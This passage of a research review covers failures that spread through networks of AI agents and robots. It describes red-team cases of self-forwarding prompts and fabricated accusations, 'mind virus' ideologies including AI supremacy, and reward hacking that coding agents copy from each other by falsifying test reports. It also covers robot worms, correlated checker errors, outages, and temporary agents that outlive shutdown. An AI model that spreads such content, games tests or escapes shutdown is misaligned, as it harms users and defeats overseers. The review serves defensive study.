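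A budget rule ended the outbreak after all six agents in the group had passed the message on. Because the result comes from one small group, it does not establish a rate for the platform as a whole. It also does not show how far the message would have travelled if the other agents could have received it.

In a case that reached more agents, the testers manipulated one agent into falsely posting that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support the post. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented more evidence. One agent that called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" got more downvotes than upvotes. The agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of the comments, so the total slightly overstates how widely the accusation spread.

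The accusation spread even though it did not tell those agents to repeat it. Comments and votes made the post more visible, which drew more of both. In the other test, the message spread through an instruction to forward it. An analyst who looks only for explicit instructions to copy a message would miss the forum route.

Agents also reworded what they passed on. The testers asked one agent to collect personal details about another agent's user, and it turned the request into a friendly questionnaire. After that first hop, no trace of the original sender remained. Rewording is a problem for one safeguard that Microsoft Research proposes, a limit on the number of hops. A reworded message looks like a new one, so its count would start again at zero unless the platform recorded which message it came from. The other proposals include limits on sending rates, quarantine for suspected outbreaks,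 and logs that show where information originated.

A few agents became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Protective habits can evidently spread through the same channels as attacks. It is less clear how much these habits helped, because the testers had no matching platform without the manifesto for comparison.

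### Ideas that recruit their hosts

Papadopoulos and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, studied "mind viruses", their term for ideas or goals that lead agents who adopt them to pass them on. They tested four ideologies. Two were mostly benign, devotion to whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. Of the two harmful ones, one called for a single country's dominance and the other for AI's dominance over humans. An automated search produced the texts used to spread these ideologies by repeatedly varying candidates and keeping those that spread best.

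In the first setting, six agents shared a programming project for 30 turns each. One held the ideology from the start and could only send messages to its teammates. The researchers counted a teammate as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end. This test is fairly demanding, since it excludes agents that discussed whales for a while and then went back to work.

Benign ideas spread in nearly every model. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the team drifted from its assignment and began writing software to translate whale calls. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt it. Even among the Gemini agents that adopted it, seriously harmful actions were rare. They often talked about converting or "purging" teammates that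 had not joined, but they probed the cloud service that hosted them in only one trial in 20.

The spread weakened sharply when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who then had to pass the text on to the rest. Most outbreaks failed at this second hop. Part of the reason is that the researchers had selected texts that succeeded in teams where the first agent could write to everyone, and had not selected for texts that still worked when a teammate relayed them.

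In the other setting, two agents that had never met exchanged messages for up to ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the conversation, leaving only the files, and paired infected agents with new partners. This time the search selected texts that survived two such hops, and some of these went on spreading for ten hops. The weak second hop is therefore a property of particular texts and layouts, and a scenario shouldn't treat it as a natural barrier.

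Ideologies often faded as agents passed them on. A text about American dominance turned into a remark that agents depend on a certain type of computer and operating system. Agents kept leaving messages for the next agent, but the messages retained less and less of the original content. The diluted versions sometimes spread just as well as the originals.

The researchers also tried texts that asked for a specific action, ranging from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had resisted the harmful ideologies, spread the texts for all four actions in the main tests. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, although it too had been immune to AI supremacy in the programming team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost completely. A model that refuses one kind of content may accept another, so a model should only be called immune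 to a particular type of content. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

Agents without a task or a defined role were the easiest to infect. A task protected the others largely by distracting them, because an infected agent would turn to its unfinished work and not pass the idea on. Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted incoming messages less.

### A short warning and its limits

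The defence that took the least effort worked best. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions explaining that some ideas promote their own spread, and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of such an idea. This almost entirely stopped the action texts from spreading. Some warned agents also persuaded their infected partners to remove the content from their files.

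The researchers then ran the search again against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the warning in place. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, no candidate had spread beyond one hop. This is better evidence than a test against old texts alone, though it covers only one model and one search method.

The warning probably works so well because it describes the instruction to copy, the one feature these texts needed. When that instruction became vague, agents stopped copying. But some influences can spread without one. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Weckbecker and colleagues, "Thought Virus", in which apparently harmless conversation shifted agents' preferences about animals.

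The researchers also looked for mind viruses outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing one large spam campaign from 1.4 million posts made up to March 2026, they found about 2,000 posts that seemed to be attempts to start an outbreak, but no convincing case of sustained spread from agent to agent. In the most prominent attempt, seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the traffic, and when they stopped, the other agents soon stopped too. One invented religion lasted slightly longer, possibly because humans took an interest in it.

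Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk, and the evidence supports this. A text that works takes effort to produce and may fail on the next model. An attacker often has easier options, such as flooding a forum with automated posts or breaking into one agent that already has access to a shared machine. Developers' general efforts to stop models from following harmful requests also reduce the risk.

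The conclusion depends on how companies use agents, which could change. If an agent with valuable permissions accepts messages only from other agents inside a company, self-copying text may be the only way to reach it. An established infection would also be hard to remove, since any agent left uncleaned could reinfect the others. Yang and colleagues found that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread.

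### Whether the two studies disagree

Microsoft's message reached every agent in its group, while many of the mind viruses stopped spreading at the second hop. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies counted different things as spread.

| | Microsoft Research | Papadopoulos and colleagues, team | Papadopoulos and colleagues, chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Six on a live platform | Six on a shared project | Successive pairs of strangers |
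| Shared history | Weeks | None | None |
| Content | A request for data | An ideology | An ideology or an action |
| Counted as spread | Obeying and forwarding once | Advocating the idea in memory | Storing content likely to be passed on |

Microsoft's agents only had to obey the message once, within minutes, so it didn't need to change their goals or persist after a session ended. That is much easier to achieve than getting an agent to record an ideology as its own. Microsoft's agents also had reasons to cooperate because they had traded and talked for weeks, whereas the agents in the chain had no prior contact.

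The studies also had different aims. Microsoft's testers looked for weaknesses and reported case studies of attacks that worked, which show what is possible on a busy platform. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured how often spread succeeded under varying conditions, so their results are more useful for estimating how likely spread is.

The two studies could still conflict. If the warning is as effective as it seems, it should stop Microsoft's circulating message, which contained exactly the kind of request the warning describes. Neither study tested the warning against that message, but doing so would be inexpensive.

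### Reward hacking without an attacker

In both studies, somebody first placed hostile or peculiar content in the network. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, instead studied a bad habit that an agent can pick up in training. Developers often train programming agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, usually from an automatic test. Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the task, for example by making a failed test look like a pass.

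The researchers, from Meta and Duke University, trained small models on documents about how such tests work and then rewarded them for passing a test with known loopholes. The models learned to cheat. The researchers then used two of these models as teammates for agents without this training. Each new agent saw several of its teammate's passing solutions to other problems before writing its own. Hu and colleagues counted a solution as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary test and failed a stricter test on which the tricks didn't work.

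One teammate mostly altered how test results were reported, and the other mostly ended the test early. The table gives the share of hacked solutions for seven of the 14 models tested, after each model had seen ten examples.

| Model that saw the examples | Teammate altered test reports | Teammate ended tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
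| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Much stronger models learned to cheat from small ones. The altered reports spread more than the other trick, perhaps because the files involved look like ordinary testing tools that a programmer might reuse. Most of the weaker models hardly copied either trick, but Hu and colleagues caution that this can reflect a lack of skill as well as good behaviour.

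A low hack rate on the first attempt can also understate the risk. After seeing ten examples of altered test reports, GPT-5.5 produced a hack in 25 percent of the cases where it failed a problem and got the error report back. The habit also carried over when the cheating models did a different job, writing plain-language plans for other agents to carry out. Some of those agents produced hacks, whereas plans from an untrained model led to almost none.

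These solutions spread because they pass the test, and the network gives passing solutions to the next agent as examples. They contain no instruction to pass anything on, so a warning about such instructions would not catch them. Reward hacking therefore falls somewhere between a passive error and a self-copying instruction.

Hu and colleagues derive a condition for growth. Suppose a small share x of the passing solutions in circulation are hacks, and each agent looks at k of them. The chance that it sees one hack is then about kx. If it copies that hack with probability θ, about kθx of all attempts become new hacks. Meanwhile a share u of attempts pass without any hacked example. The share of hacks among the next set of passing solutions is therefore about

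x × kθ / u,

and hacks become more common when kθ/u is greater than 1.

Suppose that agents see five examples and copy a lone hack 10 percent of the time. If they can solve 80 percent of the problems without hacking, the factor is 0.63 and the hacks die out. If the problems are harder and they can solve only 30 percent, the factor is 1.67 and the hacks multiply, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat. Good solutions limit the spread of hacks, much as recovery limits the spread in the model of false claims, but agents produce too few good solutions on hard problems to stop it.

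The experiments fit this pattern. Across the full set of problems, genuine solutions generally diluted the hacks as code passed from agent to agent. On hard problems, hacks persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one type of hack became more common. Agents also added code comments defending the hack, and these became more persuasive along the chain.

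Several coordinating agents also assigned more tasks to the cheating model than to an honest version of it. A coordinator can therefore increase the whole network's exposure to hacks without producing one itself.

Asking agents to review their own code reduced hacking in every model tested, though most models still produced some hacks. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks, and several let almost none through, but these strict reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers did worse when they could see that the code had passed the ordinary test, so a reviewer probably should not see the result it is checking.

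These experiments involved no attacker, but the researchers arranged for the first models to learn the tricks. The results show what can happen once one agent cheats, but not how often ordinary training produces such an agent.

### From one robot to the next

Robots can pass on hostile software without anyone manipulating a language model. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) covers a flaw in the wireless set-up of robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, which gave an attacker complete control. The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the flaw on 20 September 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists four affected robot models, two of them humanoid.

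Makris and Finisterre called the flaw "wormable" because an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. Their published demonstration only rebooted a robot. They plausibly inferred that an infection could spread because the flaw gave attackers wireless access and complete control. Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes.

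Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026) describes a stage demonstration in Shanghai, later in 2025, in which an attack on one Unitree humanoid spread to others nearby. An investment firm's article is a weak source for a technical claim, but it is enough reason not to say that nobody had shown such spread that year.

A separate set of flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid became public in August 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Olivier Laflamme, who discovered them, tested how the attack spreads between two robots in the same room. By then, Unitree had closed a weakness in its online service that the wireless attack relied on. But The Hacker News could not confirm that any release of the robot's own software fixed the flaws (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

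Two robots in a room are very different from a warehouse fleet, and none of these reports documents an outbreak at a working site. But an outbreak among robots could do more physical harm than one on a forum. Laflamme warns that an attacker could switch off collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

Bluetooth's short range limits how far an infection can jump, but a moving robot can carry it farther. In the hospital example, a delivery robot could pick up an infection near the entrance and carry it to every ward on its round. It could also infect another contractor's machines if they shared the flaw. A diagram of who sends messages to whom would not show these links. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated wireless network, which removes the links.

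## Failures through shared dependencies and overload

An isolated wireless network keeps infections away from robots, but they can still fail together without any infection or false messages. If they all rely on the same model, server or traffic light, one fault affects them all. One robot's breakdown may also leave the others with more work than they can handle. Cutting links helps against an infection but can worsen an overload, because it leaves fewer machines to share the work.

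### Checkers that miss the same faults

Suppose three agents check the same work and each misses 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that 30 percent of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a type of phrasing that misleads the model all three run on. All three checkers miss those faults, which make up 3 percent of the total. Each checker also misses about 7 percent of faults independently, so all three miss another 0.07³, or roughly 3 in 10,000. In total, about 3 faults in 100 get through, thirty times as many as before.

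Adding checkers hardly helps. Two let through about 3.5 percent of faults, three let through 3.0 percent, and a hundred would still let through 3 percent. Even if only 1 percent of misses were shared, about 2 in 1,000 faults would get past three checkers, twice as many as if none were shared.

Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong options. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

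Replacing the 30 percent in the calculation with the 60 percent would be a mistake, because the 60 percent describes what two models answer when both are wrong. The calculation needs the chance that the second checker misses a fault the first has missed. An analyst can measure that chance by planting known faults and counting how many of the first checker's misses the second also misses. That share would be 10 percent for independent checkers and about 35 percent for the checkers in the example.

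The agreement figures may also overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models, so two models may choose the same one without being especially alike. And when the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same error. This could partly explain why the study also found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

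### When mixing models helps

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. In the set of 349 models, a common company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and a common architecture added 7.6. In the set of 71, a common company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a much larger effect in that set, where two models one standard deviation above the average in accuracy agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Buying the best model from each of three companies may therefore provide less variety than expected. Kim and colleagues also found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

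Mixing checkers helps when the new one doesn't share the common cause of failure, and a weaker checker of this kind can help more than a stronger one that does share it. In the example, 3 in 100 faults get through. Replacing the third checker with an unrelated one that also misses 10 percent cuts this to about 3.5 in 1,000, and an unrelated one that misses 20 percent cuts it to 7 in 1,000. An upgraded checker that misses only 5 percent but has the same blind spot as the others leaves it at 3 in 100.

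These gains disappear if the checkers vote, because the two that share a blind spot outvote the third. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent and at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The alternative is to let any one checker stop the work, which causes more false alarms. If three checkers each wrongly reject 5 percent of good work, together they may reject as much as 14 percent.

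*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. No method of choosing among the models' answers would have helped with those questions. A different kind of check might help, such as a sensor, a conventional test program, or a person who goes to look at the footbridge.

When agents share the same judgement, someone rejected by one is also likely to be rejected by the others. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, rank applicants and interview the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, but the result suggests that a second agent assigned to cases the first got wrong may repeat the same mistakes.

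### A fleet that lost its connection

Agents built on different models can still depend on the same service. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's count of at least 100 cars and local reports of passengers stuck for nearly two hours. Other drivers rear-ended some of the stationary cars, but nobody was injured.

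The most likely cause is a lost connection. According to 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article marking a hundred days since the stoppage, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure more likely than a fault in the driving software. But Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), which covers the service's partial return after four months.

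Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, so the known stoppages affected roughly a tenth of it. Either most of the cars were off the road that evening or the fault reached only part of the system.

On this account, the stoppage was a common-cause failure. No car made another stop, and repairing any one of them beforehand would not have prevented the stoppage. The jams and collisions that followed were a short cascade from the taxis to other road users. The safety rule was partly responsible, because stopping is reasonable when one car cannot tell how to proceed on a quiet street, but not when a hundred cars do it on main roads. A draft national standard completed in June would require a driverless car to keep itself safe with its own equipment when communication or remote help fails.

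The cloud outages of late 2025 had a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists a failure at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October and others soon afterwards at Microsoft's Azure and the network company Cloudflare. The paper describes outages of this type as a breakdown in one layer of one organisation that takes away critical services from many apparently unrelated ones. Businesses that lost the same provider at the same moment suffered a common-cause failure, which then cascaded to customers whose own systems were healthy but who relied on those businesses. A shared signal can have the same effect as a shared provider, as when many agents react at once to one electricity price.

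### Ten depots and one breakdown

In an overload, the remaining parts have to take on the work of the one that failed. Suppose ten delivery depots each run at 80 percent of capacity and one fails. If the other nine share its work equally, each rises to about 89 percent and stays within capacity. If only the two nearest depots share it, each takes on an extra 40 percent of its capacity, reaches 120 percent and fails.

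In a ring of ten depots, the collapse then continues around the whole ring. Each of the two failed neighbours has only one working neighbour left, which takes on its entire load and reaches 200 percent. The next pair reaches 280 percent, the pair after that reaches 360 percent, and the last depot is left with the load of all ten.

The outcome depends on how many depots share the load. If k depots share the work of a failed one, they can handle it only if each was running at or below k/(k + 1) of its capacity. This limit is 67 percent for two depots and 90 percent for nine. If depots run at 80 percent, at least four must share the load, and four would have no spare capacity left.

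By contrast, false claims in the spreading model died out in the ring and spread fastest in the full mesh. In an overload, each link gives an agent or robot another way to get help. An analyst who recommends adding or removing links therefore has to say what those links carry.

When all depots share the load, a second failure brings the remaining eight to exactly 100 percent of capacity. A third brings the remaining seven to 114 percent, and they all fail together. The pooled network survives failures that would destroy the ring, but it shows little outward sign of trouble before it collapses.

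Depots can stop the cascade by refusing excess work. If the two neighbours in the ring accept orders only up to 100 percent of capacity, each takes on half of the extra orders it would otherwise receive. The network then loses 5 percent of its deliveries but keeps nine depots running. Electricity companies do something similar when they cut off some customers to save the grid. The hospital's robots could also refuse excess work, provided somebody has decided in advance which deliveries can wait.

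### Thresholds, loads and mutual dependence

Much of what researchers know about such failures comes from three models. In the earliest, from *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), a node fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. A depot in the ring fails after one of its two neighbours does, while a depot in the pooled network fails only after three of the other nine have. Unlike the spreading model for false claims, this rule can also represent an agent that gives in only when several colleagues agree.

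Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour is enough to bring it down. A large cascade can start from one failure only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that extends through the network. If nodes fail once 18 percent of their neighbours have failed, those with five or fewer neighbours are vulnerable. In simulations with this threshold, large cascades occurred when nodes had between about one and six links on average. With fewer links, the network was too fragmented for a failure to spread, and with more links, most nodes were too stable to fail.

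The most worrying networks are those just inside the upper limit. Watts started 1,000 cascades in such a network with random shocks. Nearly all died out quickly, but one spread through the whole network, and the shock that started it looked no different from the others. A long record of harmless small failures is therefore weak evidence that a densely connected network is safe. However, the model uses random networks whose nodes never recover, and Watts says there was too little data on real cascades to test which pattern they follow.

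Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, also published in 2002, made the load explicit. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route, and a node's load is the number of such routes passing through it. Its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L,

where L is its initial load and α is its spare capacity. (A depot at 80 percent of capacity has an α of 0.25.) When a node disappears, traffic takes new routes. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails, and the traffic moves again.

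In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, where a few nodes carried most of the traffic, removing one of the busiest with α at 0.2 shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Removing a random node usually did little. When every node had exactly three links, there was no cascade even with α as low as 0.05. However, an even load protects a network only if displaced work can spread widely. The ring of depots is perfectly even and still collapses.

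The ring is also misleading because overloads need not appear next to the failed part. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applied the Motter–Lai model to the British electricity grid and found that losing one line could overload distant ones. Checking only the neighbours of a failed part would miss these overloads. The model is a rough guide to real systems, where traffic doesn't flow equally between all pairs of nodes, capacity isn't always proportional to normal load, and engineers can sometimes repair a node before the next one fails.

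*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need electricity from the stations. Each node has one partner in the other network, and it works only while that partner works and it remains connected to the main body of its own network. When a station fails, its partner computer fails too, which may disconnect other computers from their network and cause their partner stations to fail.

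A single random network whose nodes have four links on average keeps a large connected group of nodes until about 75 percent of its nodes fail. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse after a loss of about 39 percent. The single network shrinks gradually, but the pair still has about 31 percent of its nodes working at the critical point and almost none after a slightly larger loss. Hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they help much less in the pair because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

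*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), showed that this collapse becomes gradual once enough nodes can work without a partner, for example because a server has its own emergency power. The review also includes a well-known map of a simulated cascade through Italy's power and communication networks, in which each server depends on the nearest power station. The map illustrates how the model behaves on those networks, although most readers take it for a reconstruction of the 2003 blackout. The model counts any group of nodes cut off from the main network as failed, but a hospital with a generator can run on its own for a while.

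None of the three models includes an operator who notices the problem and acts. Analysts shouldn't use the models' exact thresholds in a scenario, but they can use the models to decide what to ask about a real network: how many failures a part can tolerate, what takes over its work if it fails, and whether its backup depends on the part itself.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its driverless taxis drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee that it can cross, and waits for a reply.

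This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo said in its earlier account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment, and the rule had been good enough in smaller outages.

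A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They keep up when 18 arrive each minute, but at 24 the queue grows by four cars a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting and the newest will wait six minutes. If each waiting car also blocks a street and causes more cars behind it to need help, requests arrive even faster.

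There is some evidence for that last step. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith pointed to images of Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars. Smith also speculated that poor queue management could have made delays spiral. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Reid and colleagues include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of agent networks, and the Waymo event is a fairly clear example.

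The harm the cars did is harder to establish. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. The company knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved a car by hand. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard that Waymo cars had blocked some emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

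Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in such requests and can mark a whole region as blacked out. A product director told a city hearing that cars in a marked region no longer need to ask for help at traffic lights without power (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent the same queue, but it also creates a new shared dependency, since a region marked by mistake would mislead every car in it at once.

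The repair addressed only power cuts, and the fleet has since got stuck for other reasons. Dozens of cars were stranded in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused the service again after cars that couldn't handle flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

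| Event | Common cause | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Dark traffic lights | Requests overloaded the remote staff, and waiting cars blocked others |
| Cloud outages, late 2025 | Customers relied on the same provider | Businesses that relied on those customers lost service too |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Probably a lost cloud connection | Jams and rear-end collisions |
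| San Francisco fireworks, July 2026 | The same traffic jam | Some stranded cars ran out of power |
| San Francisco floods, November 2026 | The same flooded streets | Stuck cars held up other traffic |

Each event in the table began with a common cause, and the damage then spread further. The power cut is the only event that an overload of the operator's own staff clearly made worse.

### Responders that act on the system they are repairing

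Companies can also use agents to respond to failures. An automated responder monitors a system, diagnoses faults and tries to repair them, for example by restarting a server or moving its work elsewhere. It can react within seconds, which helps when an overload spreads in minutes. But the responder is also part of the network, and its repairs change the loads on the other parts.

In the ring of depots, a responder causes the collapse by sending a failed depot's orders to the two nearest ones, although each of its decisions looks sensible. Restarting the depot may not help either. If it reopens to its usual orders plus a backlog, it can fail again and send the work back to its neighbours. A responder that judges success by whether the depot reopened would count each restart as a repair.

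In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects a serious outage of this kind. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, was responding to Boris Tane, a software founder who wants agents to handle incidents first and call a person only when they meet something genuinely new. Hochstein agrees that agents will fix many incidents. For the rest, Tane's plan relies on agents recognising that a problem is beyond them, but Hochstein fears that they will keep trying and make it worse. The engineers who eventually step in would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, and they might have to work against agents still attempting repairs.

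This is a forecast, and the closest evidence comes from aircraft. Woods summarises a 2025 re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes counteracted the crew's attempts to recover or hid another system's misbehaviour. Some compensated for a fault until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Connections between systems also spread faults to parts that would otherwise have been unaffected, and could turn a backup into a single point of failure. These cases show that an automated responder can interfere with the people trying to help, even in an industry that tests its equipment far more thoroughly than most software companies do. Because the study covered only flights that went wrong, it can't show how often automation prevents accidents.

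Responders also reintroduce mutual dependence. An agent that repairs a cloud service may need that service to log in, read the fault reports or run its own model. If the service then fails, the agent fails too, and neither can be restarted without outside help. A separate connection and a model that runs outside the service protect a responder from this kind of failure, as emergency power protects a server.

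Aircraft crews often recovered by reconfiguring the automation, which suggests that engineers need a quick way to switch off a responder without going through the failing system. A limit on repeated repairs would also help. If two restarts haven't improved the health of the network, the agent should stop and call someone. Health has to be measured across the whole network, since a depot can look much better for a few minutes only because its neighbours have taken on its work.

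## When a spreading failure becomes loss of control

A cascade becomes a loss of control when the people responsible can no longer correct or stop it in time. An engineer who takes over from an automated responder may still be able to end the failure within minutes. Waymo could suspend its whole service in San Francisco even when its remote staff were overwhelmed.

Chin and colleagues describe staying in control as a repeating loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. STPA, a method for finding hazards, also examines this kind of loop. In a network of agents, five conditions can break the loop, and they need not all hold at once.

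### Five conditions

Staff may lose control of a failure that spreads faster than they can respond. As an invented example, suppose the number of faulty agents doubles every five minutes, and staff need five minutes to notice the failure, ten to find its source and five to stop it. In those 20 minutes, one faulty agent becomes 16. If the response takes 50 minutes, one becomes 1,024, provided the network is that large. A delay that would hardly matter in a slow failure can therefore decide the outcome of a fast one.

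Putting a person in charge of approvals doesn't guarantee a timely response. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers with too many requests come to trust automated outputs, approve them by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge them. They suggest slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many reviewers catch under a normal workload.

Operators may also be unable to tell which agent caused the failure. The record can have gaps, or it can be complete but too complex for anyone to identify the decisive step. Sometimes no decisive step exists, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Without knowing the cause, operators can still end the failure by switching everything off, but they cannot stop only the part responsible.

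Halting a system also requires authority over it. The hospital can recall its own delivery robots from a blocked lift, but not the cleaning contractor's machines, and the contractor's duty manager may not answer the phone.

A coordinating agent often starts temporary agents to do parts of a job, and these can keep running unseen after the coordinator is switched off or crashes. Reid and colleagues recommend that a coordinator pass its own shutdown order on to its temporary agents, that these agents expire after a set time, and that the platform cap how many can run at once. The expiry time looks especially useful, because a coordinator that has crashed can't pass on an order.

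Finally, stopping everything may cause more disruption than people will accept. A supervisor who recalls all the robots leaves the wards without deliveries until staff can carry the medicines by hand. If the evidence is unclear, the supervisor may be tempted to wait another ten minutes, which in the example above quadruples the number of faulty agents. The disruption also gets worse as people come to rely on the network, since the hospital may no longer employ anyone who knows the old delivery rounds. Even a slow failure can then escape control because nobody is willing to accept the disruption of stopping it.

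### Who can halt a cascade

Authority depends mostly on who runs the agents. In an August 2026 report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort networks into three tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as when an insurer's own agents process its claims. The organisation can revoke permissions, read every log and switch off the whole system without anyone else's consent. It may still fail to contain a failure if the failure spreads too fast, its cause is unclear, delegated agents keep running or stopping it costs too much.

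Under federated governance, several organisations connect their agents under shared rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. Each organisation can stop only its own agents. Halting the rest depends on what the members agreed and built beforehand, such as automatic limits that slow or pause activity when it passes a threshold. Without shared records, each member sees only its own part of the chain of events. In the doubling example, if it takes an extra half-hour to find and persuade another organisation's engineer, the number of faulty agents grows from 16 to 1,024.

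Actions are also harder to undo once they cross an organisation's boundary. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company still controls its agent, but the seller has a deal, and the only practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel.

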